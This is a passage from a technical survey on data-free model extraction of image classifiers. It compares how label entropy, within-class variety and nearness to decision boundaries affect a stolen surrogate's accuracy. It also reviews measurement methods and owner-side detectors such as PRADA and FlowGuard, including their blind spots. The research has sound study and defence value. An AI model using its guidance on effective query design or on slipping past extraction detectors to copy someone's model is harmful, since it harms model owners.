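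The entropy penalty mattered less for easier tasks. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points on SVHN and 0.6 on MNIST. *IDEAL* also restarts the generator from random weights in every round, and leaving out this step lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 13.5 points, more than twice as much as removing the penalty did. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over three runs but did not count how many images the *target* put in each class, so we can only assume that the penalty raised accuracy by improving the target's class balance.

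### Entropy and accuracy across six sets of queries

*Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* makes the strongest claim for diversity, treating the label entropy of the queries as the key to a surrogate's performance. Its main evidence is a comparison of the six query sets from the second section, sent to a CIFAR-10 target with 93.0% accuracy.

| Queries | Label entropy (nats) | Surrogate's accuracy |
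|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| The paper's own generator | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Entropy and accuracy have a correlation of 0.98, and the sets rank in the same order on both except for SVHN and noise. But there are only six points, and the correlation mostly reflects the wide gap between three sets that are high on both measures and three that are low on both. Within the lower group, accuracy doubles from CelebA to SVHN while entropy barely changes.

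Similarity to the training data could explain much of the same pattern. CIFAR-10 is the training data, CIFAR-100 is the most similar to it, and faces, house numbers and noise are all very different. The paper answers this objection with the generator, whose images look nothing like CIFAR-10 to a person but did about as well as CIFAR-100. This is a good argument against visual similarity, though it rests on one of the six points. The paper also shows that the target's internal features for the generated images are closer to those for real images than its features for noise are, so similarity in the target's features could still explain the pattern.

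The number of different images is another confounder. The generator could make a new image for each of its 20 million queries, while CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images. Quantity alone wasn't enough, since 20 million noise images gave 32.8%. But it may have helped the generator, despite its lower entropy, match CIFAR-100.

A second experiment in the paper avoids some of these problems by comparing generators with each other. The entropy of the generated images and the surrogate's accuracy again rose and fell together as the number and size of the generator's convolutional layers changed. With no convolutional layers, the generated images were no better than noise. However, a weaker generator probably also makes less varied images within each class, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of class balance either.

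### High accuracy with low entropy

The paper also reports a counterexample from the same setup, in which the generator of Truong and colleagues produced images with comparatively low entropy but the surrogate still reached 86.9% accuracy. The paper notes that diversity is therefore not the only factor and suggests that difficult queries can also produce an accurate surrogate. This fits the generator's design, which is to search for queries on which the surrogate and the target model disagree.

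A sample of images can have low entropy even when the whole run covers the classes well, if the generator moves from class to class. With 86.9% accuracy, the surrogate must also output at least nine of the ten classes. The counterexample is therefore evidence that queries don't need to be evenly spread at every moment, but much weaker evidence that coverage is unnecessary.

The paper's own generator drops the disagreement loss and trains only on an entropy penalty, again using the surrogate's answers. With this generator, the surrogate reached 88.5% accuracy and 92.1% agreement, compared with 86.9% and 89.3% with the Truong generator. Accuracy was also higher for all six surrogate architectures tested, by 0.8 points (ResNet-34) to 9.0 points (VGG-16). The method of Sanyal and colleagues, which also has a diversity term, did better still in each case, by up to 1.7 points.

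An entropy penalty can thus replace the search for disagreement, at least on CIFAR-10. The comparison slightly favours the entropy method, because its generator doesn't need to query the target, so all 20 million queries go to training the surrogate. The Truong method uses five in seven of its queries for this. The extra training queries probably make little difference, since accuracy improved little beyond 10 million queries.

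The surrogate's loss function affected accuracy much more than the choice of generator. With queries from the entropy-trained generator, the surrogate reached 88.5% accuracy using the ℓ1 loss on logits, but only 75.8% using Kullback–Leibler divergence. The choice of loss can therefore lower accuracy by nearly 13 points even when the queries are well spread across classes.

*IDEAL* reports a nearly opposite result. When Zhang and colleagues removed the confidence term, leaving the generator with only the entropy penalty, the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.68%, no better than guessing. The experiments differ in several ways, including the number of queries (250,000 against 20 million), but the form of the labels is a likely cause. A generator can satisfy an entropy penalty by producing images that the surrogate is all equally unsure about, as in set A in the second section. Soft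 labels for such images still carry information about all ten classes, whereas the hard labels might all be the same class. If this explanation is right, an entropy penalty needs either soft labels or another term that rewards confident answers.

### Three ways to reward entropy

The researchers behind the entropy-trained generator also compared three versions of its reward. Write s(x) for the surrogate's list of class probabilities on image x, and h(x) for its hard label, written as a list with 1 for the top class and 0 for the others. For a batch of N images, the generator maximises one of these:

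$$R_{\text{batch}}=H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}s(x_j)\Big),\qquad R_{\text{sample}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}H\big(s(x_j)\big),\qquad R_{\text{label}}=H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}h(x_j)\Big).$$

The first version, which produced the 88.5%, averages the probabilities and then takes the entropy. The second takes the entropy of each answer and then averages. The third uses the surrogate's hard labels. The paper shows the results only as a bar chart. It reports that all three worked well and that the batch version had the best accuracy and agreement on all three datasets.

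The good result for the sample version counts against the claim that diversity across classes is what matters. This reward measures only how uncertain the surrogate is about each image and leaves out the mutual information between query and label. It is highest when the surrogate is completely unsure about every image, even if all the images are identical. Its success suggests that images the surrogate is unsure about are useful in themselves, perhaps because they lie near its decision boundaries.

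The label version has a more basic problem, which is that the gradient of its reward is zero almost everywhere. A small change to an image almost never changes its top class, so the generator has nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers trained with this reward. They may have used a common workaround that treats the hard labels as soft ones when calculating the gradient. If they didn't, the generator would have stayed at its random starting weights, and the good result would mean that an untrained generator does nearly as well as a trained one. Without knowing which method they used, the comparison is weak evidence about hard-label entropy.

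### Which comparisons are fair

Ranking all these accuracies on one scale would be misleading, as Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) explain in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. They reviewed 47 papers on extracting image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knows: the type of data available, the form of the target's answers, and whether the target's architecture is known. This gives 24 combinations. They argue that two methods are comparable only if they belong to the same combination and use the same test data. No combination contains more than 11 of the papers.

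By that standard, the comparison between the entropy-trained generator and the Truong generator is fair, because neither has real data and both receive probabilities and copy the same target. Comparing either with the 68.82% from *IDEAL* is unfair, since *IDEAL* receives only hard labels and makes far fewer queries. The experiments by Nayak and colleagues and by Frank and Davis mostly use ready-made images, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how well a generator would do. The differences within each experiment are still informative, because the target and surrogate stay the same while the transfer set changes.

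A surrogate's accuracy should also be judged relative to the target's. An accuracy of 67.29% is a much better result against an 83.03% target than against a 95.48% one. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the target's accuracy, the surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the target, the query budget, and whether either model was pre-trained. Only 18 of the 47 papers state how the surrogate's weights were initialised. Of the four balance studies above, only the one on label entropy reports agreement.

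They also recommend counting the queries used to label a validation set. By the same reasoning, the count should include noise images that a copier labels and then discards because their class is already full. With those images included, balanced noise is one of the most query-intensive transfer sets in this literature.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The main experiments on balance date from 2020 to 2024. Later work supports the finding that image quality matters separately from coverage. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained a surrogate, pretrained on ImageNet, with 45,000 hard labels from a CIFAR-10 target that had 93.61% accuracy. The surrogate reached 95.29% with CIFAR-10 images and 89.43% with CINIC-10, a larger collection covering the same ten classes. It reached 77.10% with images generated by Stable Diffusion to resemble this kind of data.

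The target classified held-out artificial images with 91.40% accuracy, so it usually assigned them the intended class. Poor class coverage is therefore an unlikely reason for the 18-point gap between artificial and original images. A surrogate trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 82.31%, higher than one trained on 45,000 artificial images. Someone copying the model might not notice the problem, because the surrogate trained on artificial images scored 95.08% on held-out artificial images.

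The Truong generator's good result with low entropy may not extend to harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, Nguyen and colleagues found that the Truong method with 30 million queries reached less than half the accuracy of two newer methods with 10 million. Both newer methods reward an even spread over classes, so the result fits the idea that balance matters more as the number of classes grows. But it doesn't test that idea, because the newer methods also differ from the Truong method in other ways, and the unmatched pixel range in this study probably lowered the Truong method's accuracy.

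Other researchers have since made class balance a standard part of their methods. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) generates images and discards the surplus until every class has the same number, a step taken partly from *IDEAL*. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) uses no generator. It sets a fixed number of images per class, starts each one from smooth noise, and queries the target repeatedly to find changes that raise the probability of the intended class. Belief in balance is widespread, but methods that always balance their classes provide no new evidence for it. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 test with a modern generator, holding the images' quality constant and varying only the target's class counts.

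Some recent papers on distillation argue that classes with equal numbers of images can still be unequal in other ways. *CAE-DFKD* (2025) found that the share of generated images to which a CIFAR-100 target gave a highest probability of no more than 0.1 differed greatly between classes. Lyu and colleagues saw similar differences on CIFAR-10 and argue that treating all images equally in training keeps the student from learning the classes evenly. A class with its full quota of 5,000 images can still add very little to the surrogate's training if most of them are vague or nearly the same.

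## Measuring variety within classes and nearness to boundaries

The target's labels don't show whether 5,000 queries labelled "cat" are 5,000 different pictures or small variations on one. A hard label is also the same for an image deep inside a class and one at its boundary, so measuring nearness to a boundary requires probabilities, extra queries or a second model.

### Comparing the queries with each other

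Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because shifting an image slightly can change most of its pixel values. Researchers usually run the images through a neural network instead and compare their features, which are the values in one of the network's hidden layers. The target's owner can use the target's features. Someone copying the target has to use those of a public network or of the surrogate, and the surrogate's features keep changing during training.

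Let k(x_i, x_j) be the similarity of two images, which is 1 if their features match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. The simplest measure of variety is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of N images:

$$D=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)$$

Average pairwise distance works the same way, with distances in place of similarities. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) showed that such averages can miss duplicates. In its comparison of molecule generators, one ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity even though it produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. Its average was high because most pairs came from different clusters.

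The Vendi Score is their alternative. It puts the similarities in a matrix with N rows and N columns, divides every entry by N and takes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that follows one independent pattern. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so the score treats them the way the effective number of classes treats class shares:

$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

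N identical images score 1 and N completely dissimilar images score N. If images from different classes have a similarity of zero, the score also splits into two factors:

$$V=e^{H(p)}\prod_{c}V_c^{\,p_c}$$

The first factor is the effective number of classes, calculated from hard labels. The second is a weighted geometric mean of the within-class scores V_c.

Suppose there are two sets of queries. In both, a ten-class target confidently assigns 100 queries to each class, and images from different classes have a similarity of 0. Any two images of the same class have a similarity of 0.98 in the first set and 0 in the second.

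| | 100 near-copies per class | 100 unrelated images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Label entropy (nats) | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Average dissimilarity, whole set | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Average dissimilarity within a class | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Vendi Score within a class | 1.2 | 100 |
| Vendi Score, whole set | 12 | 1,000 |

Label entropy is maximal for both sets, although the first contains little more than ten different images. For each class of near-copies, the matrix has one eigenvalue of 0.9802 and 99 of 0.0002, which gives an entropy of 0.19 and a score of 1.2. Average dissimilarity reveals the near-copies only when it is computed within each class, because nine in ten pairs in the whole set come from different classes.

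A generator trained only on label entropy could end up producing such near-copies. The generator in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* evidently didn't, since a surrogate could hardly reach 88.5% accuracy from the equivalent of ten or twelve images.

Anyone who has the queries can calculate the Vendi Score, because it needs neither real images nor labels. If each image has d features and similarity is the dot product of two images' feature vectors, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of images, which matters with 20 million queries, but the score can't exceed d. The score also depends heavily on which features are used, so it is useful only for comparing sets measured with the same features. With Inception features, real CIFAR-10 images scored only 19.5, and images from three generators trained on CIFAR-10 scored between 12.9 and 16.9.

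Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high score. The static images in Nayak and colleagues' balance experiments are an example, at least if the similarity function compares pixels. No two were alike, but they made a very poor transfer set.

The features can also come from a classifier's answers alone. Friedman and Dieng tried this on the 1,000 classes of stacked digits that *PacGAN* also used, with the similarity

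$$k(x,x')=\sum_{y}\sqrt{p(y\mid x)\,p(y\mid x')}$$

Two generators each produced all 1,000 classes. Their effective numbers of classes were 921 and 949, and their Vendi Scores were lower, at 747 and 867. Friedman and Dieng conclude that the Vendi Score captures finer differences in diversity, but this version of the score treats two images with the same answer as identical, no matter how different they look. The score would equal the effective number of classes if every answer were certain, so the gap comes from uncertain answers, not from variety within classes.

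*SCME* uses a measure of this kind to train its generator. For a batch of B images with surrogate features z_i, Liu and colleagues minimise

$$L_{\text{intra}}=\log\sum_{i\neq j}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)$$

where sim is a similarity function. The exponential gives near-duplicates more weight than a plain average would. Liu and colleagues call this the loss for diversity within classes, but the printed sum covers every pair in the batch, including pairs from different classes. The generator could therefore lower it by moving the classes apart while the images within each class stayed the same.

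In the most systematic comparison of such measures, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, which concerns text, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether each of 21 measures ranked five datasets correctly by diversity. They advise against average pairwise distance, whose rank correlation with the true order was about half as high for Wikipedia sentences as for simulated data. On the sentences, the average correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi Score and 0.88 for Graph Entropy, the best measure. Some results changed when they took the features from another network. The test varied the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them and how far apart the categories were, but not the diversity within a category, so its ranking of the measures may not hold for the near-copies problem.

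### Comparing the queries with real images

Precision, recall, density and coverage all compare generated images with real ones from the target's task. The target's owner or a researcher with the dataset can calculate them, but a copier without data can't.

All four rely on nearest neighbours in a feature space. Around each of N real images, draw a ball B_i that just reaches the image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall reverses the roles, so it is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball around a generated image. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced the other two as more robust replacements. For M generated images y_j, they are

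$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\#\{i:\,y_j\in B_i\},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i:\,\text{some }y_j\in B_i\}.$$

Precision and density measure realism, while recall and coverage measure variety. Coverage here is a share of real images, so it differs from class coverage.

Outliers can inflate recall. A generated image far from all the others has a large ball, which may contain many real images that the generator did not come close to imitating. Coverage avoids this by drawing balls only around real images. It can still miss repetition, because one generated image is enough to cover a ball. If 1,000 well-placed queries cover every ball, adding 9,000 copies of one image leaves coverage at 100%. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable for increasingly large samples.

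Coverage also depends on k. Suppose the real and generated images come from the same distribution in equal numbers. A real image's ball contains no generated images only if the image's k nearest neighbours in the combined set are all real, which has a probability of about 1/2ᵏ. *Data-Driven Modeling of Noise Time Series with Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) uses k = 10, which gives a perfect generator an expected coverage of about 0.999. *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024) uses k = 5, which lowers it to about 0.97.

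A bigger problem for extraction is that useful queries need not resemble real images. The abstract shader pictures that Frank and Davis used would probably get a coverage near zero for CIFAR-10, yet a student trained on them reached 94.02% accuracy, so low coverage doesn't show that a transfer set is bad. The choice of features also matters. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* recommends taking them from a network with random weights, rather than one trained on ImageNet, when the images differ greatly from ImageNet photographs.

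Fréchet distance, the most common measure of image generators, is even weaker evidence. It reduces the features of each set to a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ and compares the two bell-shaped distributions with these values:

$$F=\lVert\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{real}}+\Sigma_{\text{gen}}-2(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\big)$$

This distance needs real data and combines realism and variety in one number, so a poor value could mean varied but unnatural queries or realistic but repetitive ones. A good value can also mislead. For example, if a single feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images, a generator that produced only two images, with values −1 and +1 in equal numbers, would match the mean and variance and get a perfect distance of zero.

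Some papers show a t-SNE plot instead of a number. t-SNE arranges images on a flat map so that those with similar features stay close together. It adapts to how crowded each region is, so a tight group of near-copies can take up as much of the map as a varied group. Distances between groups on the map are also unreliable.

Liu and colleagues use such a plot to compare *SCME* with EBFA, an earlier data-free method. They generated 10,000 images with each method and sent them to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which labelled most of EBFA's images "deer" but spread *SCME*'s over the classes. This is direct evidence of better class balance, though they show it as a chart without giving an entropy. They also present t-SNE maps of the real images, EBFA's and *SCME*'s side by side, and conclude that *SCME*'s images are more like the real ones and more varied within classes. Separate t-SNE maps can't support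 that comparison, and Liu and colleagues don't mention fitting all three sets to a single map. A Vendi Score for each class would have tested the claim about variety.

### The gap between the top two probabilities

A query near one of the target model's decision boundaries usually gets similar probabilities for the two classes that meet there, so the difference between the two highest probabilities is a simple measure of nearness. Calculating it takes no extra queries, but it requires soft labels because hard labels don't include probabilities.

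Liu and colleagues add up this gap over a set of queries and call the sum the boundary value:

$$\text{BV}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(T_{(1)}(x_i)-T_{(2)}(x_i)\big)$$

T₍₁₎ and T₍₂₎ are the target's two highest probabilities, and a lower value means the queries are closer to boundaries. The table gives their results for the same kind of comparison, again with 10,000 images per method. "Augmentation" means mixup. The last column follows from the average gap, since no gap can exceed 1.

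| Method | Boundary value | Average gap | Most images that could have a gap below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBFA, no augmentation | 9,150.87 | 0.915 | 9% |
| EBFA, with augmentation | 9,010.61 | 0.901 | 11% |
| *SCME*, no augmentation | 9,469.69 | 0.947 | 6% |
| *SCME*, with augmentation | 8,717.21 | 0.872 | 14% |

*SCME*'s images are closer to the boundaries than EBFA's only after augmentation. Its advantage therefore comes from blending the images and not from its generator, whose unblended images are farther from the boundaries than EBFA's and easier for the target to classify.

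Liu and colleagues conclude that *SCME* with mixup generates queries close to the decision boundary. The average gap doesn't support this for most of the images. Even the best value, 0.872, means that the target usually gives its top class a probability of around 0.9. A minority could lie very near a boundary and this figure wouldn't reveal them, so the share of queries with a small gap would be a better statistic. In a separate test, the full method produced higher surrogate accuracy and more successful attacks on the target than versions without mixup or without the diversity loss. Mixup seems to help, but it also increases the variety of the queries, so this isn't clear evidence that nearness to boundaries is the reason.

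The gap also doesn't measure an image's distance from a border. If a two-class target gives an image logits that differ by 2, the gap is 0.76. A second target that doubles every logit has the same borders, but its gap for that image is 0.96. Boundary values from different targets are therefore hard to compare. An image can also have a small gap because the target gives every class a similar probability, as with (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), in which case the gap doesn't single out one border.

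A set of 10,000 images on the border between cat and dog would score very well on nearness to boundaries while missing the other 44 pairs of classes. A fairer measure of boundary coverage would count how many different pairs appear as the top two classes among the queries with small gaps. Applying the Vendi Score to the queries for each pair would then roughly indicate whether those queries cover the whole border or cluster in one place.

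Frank and Davis provide evidence that queries near a class boundary aren't enough without variety. Their method adds pairs of images that lie just on either side of a boundary. With aircraft photographs as starting images, it helped the CIFAR-10 student and raised the accuracy of a student of a satellite-image classifier from 59.00% to 96.95%. But when the target distinguished models of aircraft and the starting images were satellite photographs, accuracy rose only from 7.17% to 10.74%. Frank and Davis attribute this result to the fine distinctions between aircraft models, and they suggest that the limited variety of the starting images held back their method in general.

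### Following two models across a border

An attacker who receives only hard labels can instead compare two surrogates, for example by counting the queries to which they assign different top classes. Such a query lies between the two surrogates' decision boundaries. The comparison requires no answers from the target, but it can easily mislead, because the surrogates may disagree almost everywhere early in training and share mistakes later.

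An image can be close to a surrogate's decision boundary but far from the target's. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, used the target's gradients to train a generator to produce images on which the target and a surrogate disagree. The target was fairly confident about most of these images, with an average top probability of about 0.8. The surrogate's average was about 0.3, which indicates that the images were close to its boundaries.

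They also report that the images were spread almost evenly over the classes, unlike EBFA's, which were concentrated in "deer". They argue that this is because an even spread is the generator's best strategy. That isn't true against a fixed surrogate, where the generator would do best by producing only the single worst image. But their result suggests that a generator with accurate gradients doesn't necessarily concentrate on a few classes.

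To test whether the borders themselves match, Micaelli and Storkey devised transition curves. The procedure compares a surrogate A with a target B.

1. Choose a real test image that both networks put in the same class i.
2. Choose another class j and change the image in small steps, using the gradient of A, so that A moves towards answering j.
3. After each step, record the probability of j according to both networks.
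4. Repeat for every other class and for many images.

If the two networks share a border, both probabilities rise together. The mean transition error is the average difference between them over N images, the C − 1 other classes and K steps:

$$\text{MTE}=\frac{1}{N(C-1)K}\sum_{n,\,j,\,t}\big|p_j^{A}-p_j^{B}\big|$$

Micaelli and Storkey compared their own surrogate, trained without real data, with one trained by ordinary distillation on real images.

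| Target's task | Surrogate trained on generated images | Surrogate trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

On SVHN, a surrogate distilled from the full training set reached 95.88% accuracy and the data-free surrogate reached 94.06%, but the data-free surrogate's borders matched the target's much better. A likely reason is that the steps follow the surrogate's gradient. If tiny changes push an input across a border that the target doesn't have, the surrogate's prediction changes and the target's stays the same. Training on generated images probably removes many of these false borders, because the generator searches for such disagreements. A low transition error is therefore most relevant to someone who wants to find inputs that fool the target.

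The size of the error depends on K and on the step size. If the surrogate switches to class j after 5 steps and the target after 15, they disagree for 10 steps, so the error is about 0.10 when K is 100 but 0.33 when K is 30. Micaelli and Storkey used 100 steps and found the same trend with other settings, but warn that papers must report both K and the step size. The measure also leaves out every image on which the networks disagree at the start, so a surrogate that mislabels most trucks is tested only on the trucks it gets right.

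The target only has to supply probabilities, since the gradients come from the surrogate. But even with 1,000 images, taking 100 steps for each of nine other classes requires 900,000 queries to the target. An attacker also has no real images to start from, and starting from generated images would test only the boundaries among those images.

### What the target's owner can measure

The target's owner sees every query and answer and has the model's weights and usually its training data, so they can calculate any of the measures above that doesn't require the copier's surrogate. Most published monitoring methods measure something else because they are designed to detect extraction rather than estimate how good the copy will be.

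Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, come closest to measuring coverage. Their targets are decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of questions such as "is the income above 40,000?". The questions divide the space of possible inputs into boxes called leaves, each with one class. For every customer and leaf, the monitor stores only the smallest and largest value of each input feature among that customer's queries. These values define a smaller box inside the leaf. With v_l for the volume of the smaller box in leaf l, V_c for the total volume of class c and p_c for the share of training data in that class, the customer's coverage is

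$$\text{coverage}=\sum_{c}p_c\,\frac{\sum_{l\in c}v_l}{V_c}.$$

A class that the queries never reach adds nothing to this measure, so it combines class coverage with how widely the queries spread within each class. In one simulation, ten customers each sent 1,000 queries. The most informative customer covered 28%, the best group of three covered 51%, and the best group of five covered 69%.

The measure can overstate coverage. Two queries at opposite corners of a leaf define a box that fills it, so the monitor records full coverage. That may be reasonable for a decision tree, since every input in a leaf gets the same answer, but the measure doesn't carry over to images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a box that spans 99% of the range of each would fill only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 parts in 100 trillion, of the space.

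Kesarwani and colleagues also propose a more direct method, in which the monitor trains its own decision tree on a customer's queries and the answers to them. The monitor then measures how much this tree reduces uncertainty about the classes in a validation set, as a percentage of the reduction the original tree achieves. This percentage estimates how much a copier could have learned, whatever the queries look like. The researchers leave neural networks to future work but suggest that a monitor could train stand-in models for them too.

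*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) checks whether the spacing between queries looks natural. For each new query, it finds the distance to the nearest stored query that the target put in the same class. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to follow a roughly normal distribution in ordinary use, but to bunch around certain values when a program creates new queries by changing old ones in fixed steps. After 100 distances, PRADA removes extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score W between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if W is below a chosen threshold.

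On a digit classifier, PRADA detected two extraction methods within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, a threshold of 0.87 also gave no false alarms but missed one of four methods. A threshold of 0.94 detected all four but gave many false alarms on sequences of photographs taken while approaching a sign. Such photographs are very similar, so the distances aren't normally distributed even though the customer is harmless. *D-ADD* (2025), a later paper on defences, notes that malicious queries get lower scores than ordinary ones but that the gap is subtle.

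PRADA uses distances within each class but doesn't measure variety, because W depends on the shape of the distribution of those distances, not their size. Juuti and colleagues included uniformly random images among their examples of harmless traffic, although noise can be enough to train a good copy of a digit classifier.

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, instead score each query by how probable it would be among legitimate inputs. They train a flow model, a network that gradually turns real images into random noise and can run in both directions. It follows a query x back to its noise z₀ and calculates

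$$\log p(x)=\log p_0(z_0)-\int_0^1\mathrm{tr}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\Big)\,dt.$$

The first term is the log-probability density of the noise. The second corrects for how much the flow f stretches or squeezes space. FlowGuard blocks queries whose result is below a threshold, which the owner sets using real images. It evaluates each query separately, so it needs no record of earlier ones.

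They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 200 real images and 200 queries from each of two data-free methods, MAZE and DisGUIDE. FDINet, the third detector in the table, checks for unusual activity inside the target model.

| Detector | MAZE queries detected | DisGUIDE queries detected | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 100% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 100% | 17% |

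FlowGuard's result fits the impression that generated queries look nothing like photographs. In a sample of ten queries, the five real images scored between 8,479 and 16,886, and the five from MAZE scored between −1,504 and −1,349. But the experiment covers one dataset, one target and one run per condition, and half of the queries were artificial. If only 1% of 10,000 queries were artificial and the error rates stayed the same, FlowGuard would correctly flag about 97 of the 100 artificial queries and wrongly flag about 1,680 of the 9,900 real images.

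A low likelihood shows that a query is unlike the training data, but the query may still be useless for copying the target. Two hundred copies of one ordinary photograph would all get the same high likelihood, even though the set has no variety, and images of static could get very low likelihoods while the target labels them all "frog". To estimate how much a surrogate could learn from a set of queries, the owner would still have to measure the set's class coverage, variety and nearness to class boundaries, or train a surrogate on the recorded answers and test it.

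## Methods that spread queries over the classes

Each method for spreading queries over the classes addresses a different suspected cause of their concentration in a few classes, so its results give some evidence about that cause. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the papers nearly always report the surrogate's accuracy but rarely count how many queries the target assigns to each class.

### Rewarding label entropy

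The most common remedy is the entropy penalty, a term in the generator's loss that gets smaller as the labels in a batch become more evenly spread. Zhang and colleagues base their version on a 2019 distillation method. Sanyal and colleagues credit the penalty to DeGAN, a 2020 distillation method that uses the target's gradients, but they compute it from the surrogate's probabilities instead. Their penalty is −H(q), the negative entropy of q, where q_k is the surrogate's probability of class k averaged over a batch of N images. Their generator minimises this together with a term from a discriminator that compares the generated images with drawings of simple shapes.

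With hard labels from an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the surrogate's accuracy by about 6 points. In a version that used photographs from ten unrelated CIFAR-100 classes instead of drawings, accuracy varied only between 69.13% and 69.66% for penalty weights from 100 to 1,000. The penalty also spread the target's own labels almost evenly over the classes, as the before-and-after plot described earlier showed. This is a rare case in which both class balance and accuracy were shown to improve.

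Keeping the images close to the drawings seems to have mattered at least as much. When the researchers stopped updating the discriminator, accuracy fell from 67.03% to 57.06% and the images degenerated. The kind of drawing mattered even more. For a ResNet-18 target, accuracy was 80.34% with large overlapping shapes, 56.30% with small ones and 85.92% with a mixture of the two.

Colour made little difference to the surrogates, which ended up at 67.03% with grey drawings and 65.84% with coloured ones, even though the target spread the grey drawings more evenly over its classes. An uneven start therefore did little harm when the generator had an entropy penalty. The target's uneven classification of unnatural images may explain why queries initially concentrate in a few classes, but that concentration need not last.

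The surrogate was also a good substitute for the target in calculating the penalty, at least with real photographs. Using 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, DeGAN reached 76.30% on CIFAR-10 with soft labels and the target's gradients, while Sanyal and colleagues reached 76.02% with hard labels and the surrogate's gradients. On a CIFAR-100 target, with CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 75.62% and 72.83%. With drawings instead of photographs, however, the surrogate of the CIFAR-100 target reached only 43.56%, even though the generator still had an entropy penalty.

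### Where the entropy penalty is weak

The penalty pushes least towards the classes that need it most. To see why, differentiate the label entropy H(q) with respect to a_k(x_i), the surrogate's logit for class k on one image:

$$\frac{\partial H(q)}{\partial a_k(x_i)}=\frac{s_k(x_i)}{N}\Big(-\ln q_k+\sum_{j}s_j(x_i)\ln q_j\Big).$$

The term −ln q_k grows as a class becomes rarer, but the factor s_k(x_i) that multiplies it shrinks faster. Suppose there are ten classes, the surrogate gives every image in a batch the same probabilities, and nine of the classes split equally what the tenth leaves. The penalty then raises the tenth class's logit about seven times as strongly when that class has a probability of 2% as when it has 0.1%. So the penalty is good at evening out classes to which the surrogate already assigns some probability, but it may do almost nothing for a class that has never appeared.

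The generator can also satisfy the penalty without covering the target's classes. It can produce the vague images discussed earlier, for which the surrogate gives every class equal probability, or images that the surrogate assigns to different classes but the target does not. For example, the surrogate could give ten different labels to ten slightly different versions of one bird picture, while the target gives them all the same label.

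Training partly corrects both problems when the target returns hard labels. The target labels the images "bird", the surrogate learns this, and the same images no longer produce high entropy. This removes the reward for these images but does not guide the generator towards a truck. With soft labels, vague images can remain a stable solution, because a surrogate that perfectly matches the target's vague predictions is just as vague. These images do less harm with soft labels, for the reason given earlier.

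### Giving the generator a class to produce

A more direct approach is to choose a class and train the generator to produce it. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator with one branch per class. The program draws random numbers z and a class n, and sends z through the n-th branch. Final layers shared by all the branches then turn the result into an image.

The first version of the training term was the cross-entropy between the target's prediction and the requested class. Because this requires the target's gradients, Zhou and colleagues replaced the target with the surrogate, arguing that the surrogate's outputs gradually approach the target's. When the requested class is truck, training therefore only pushes the image towards whatever the *surrogate* classifies as a truck. The target may assign that image to another class, such as bird, and often will early in training.

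A label loss does have one advantage over the entropy penalty. It uses the logarithm of the probability, and

$$\nabla_x\ln s_k=\nabla_x a_k-\sum_j s_j\,\nabla_x a_j.$$

The factor s_k, which weakens the gradient of the probability itself, cancels out, so the push towards a class doesn't vanish when the surrogate assigns that class a very low probability. That push may still point in a useless direction if the surrogate has never trained on that class.

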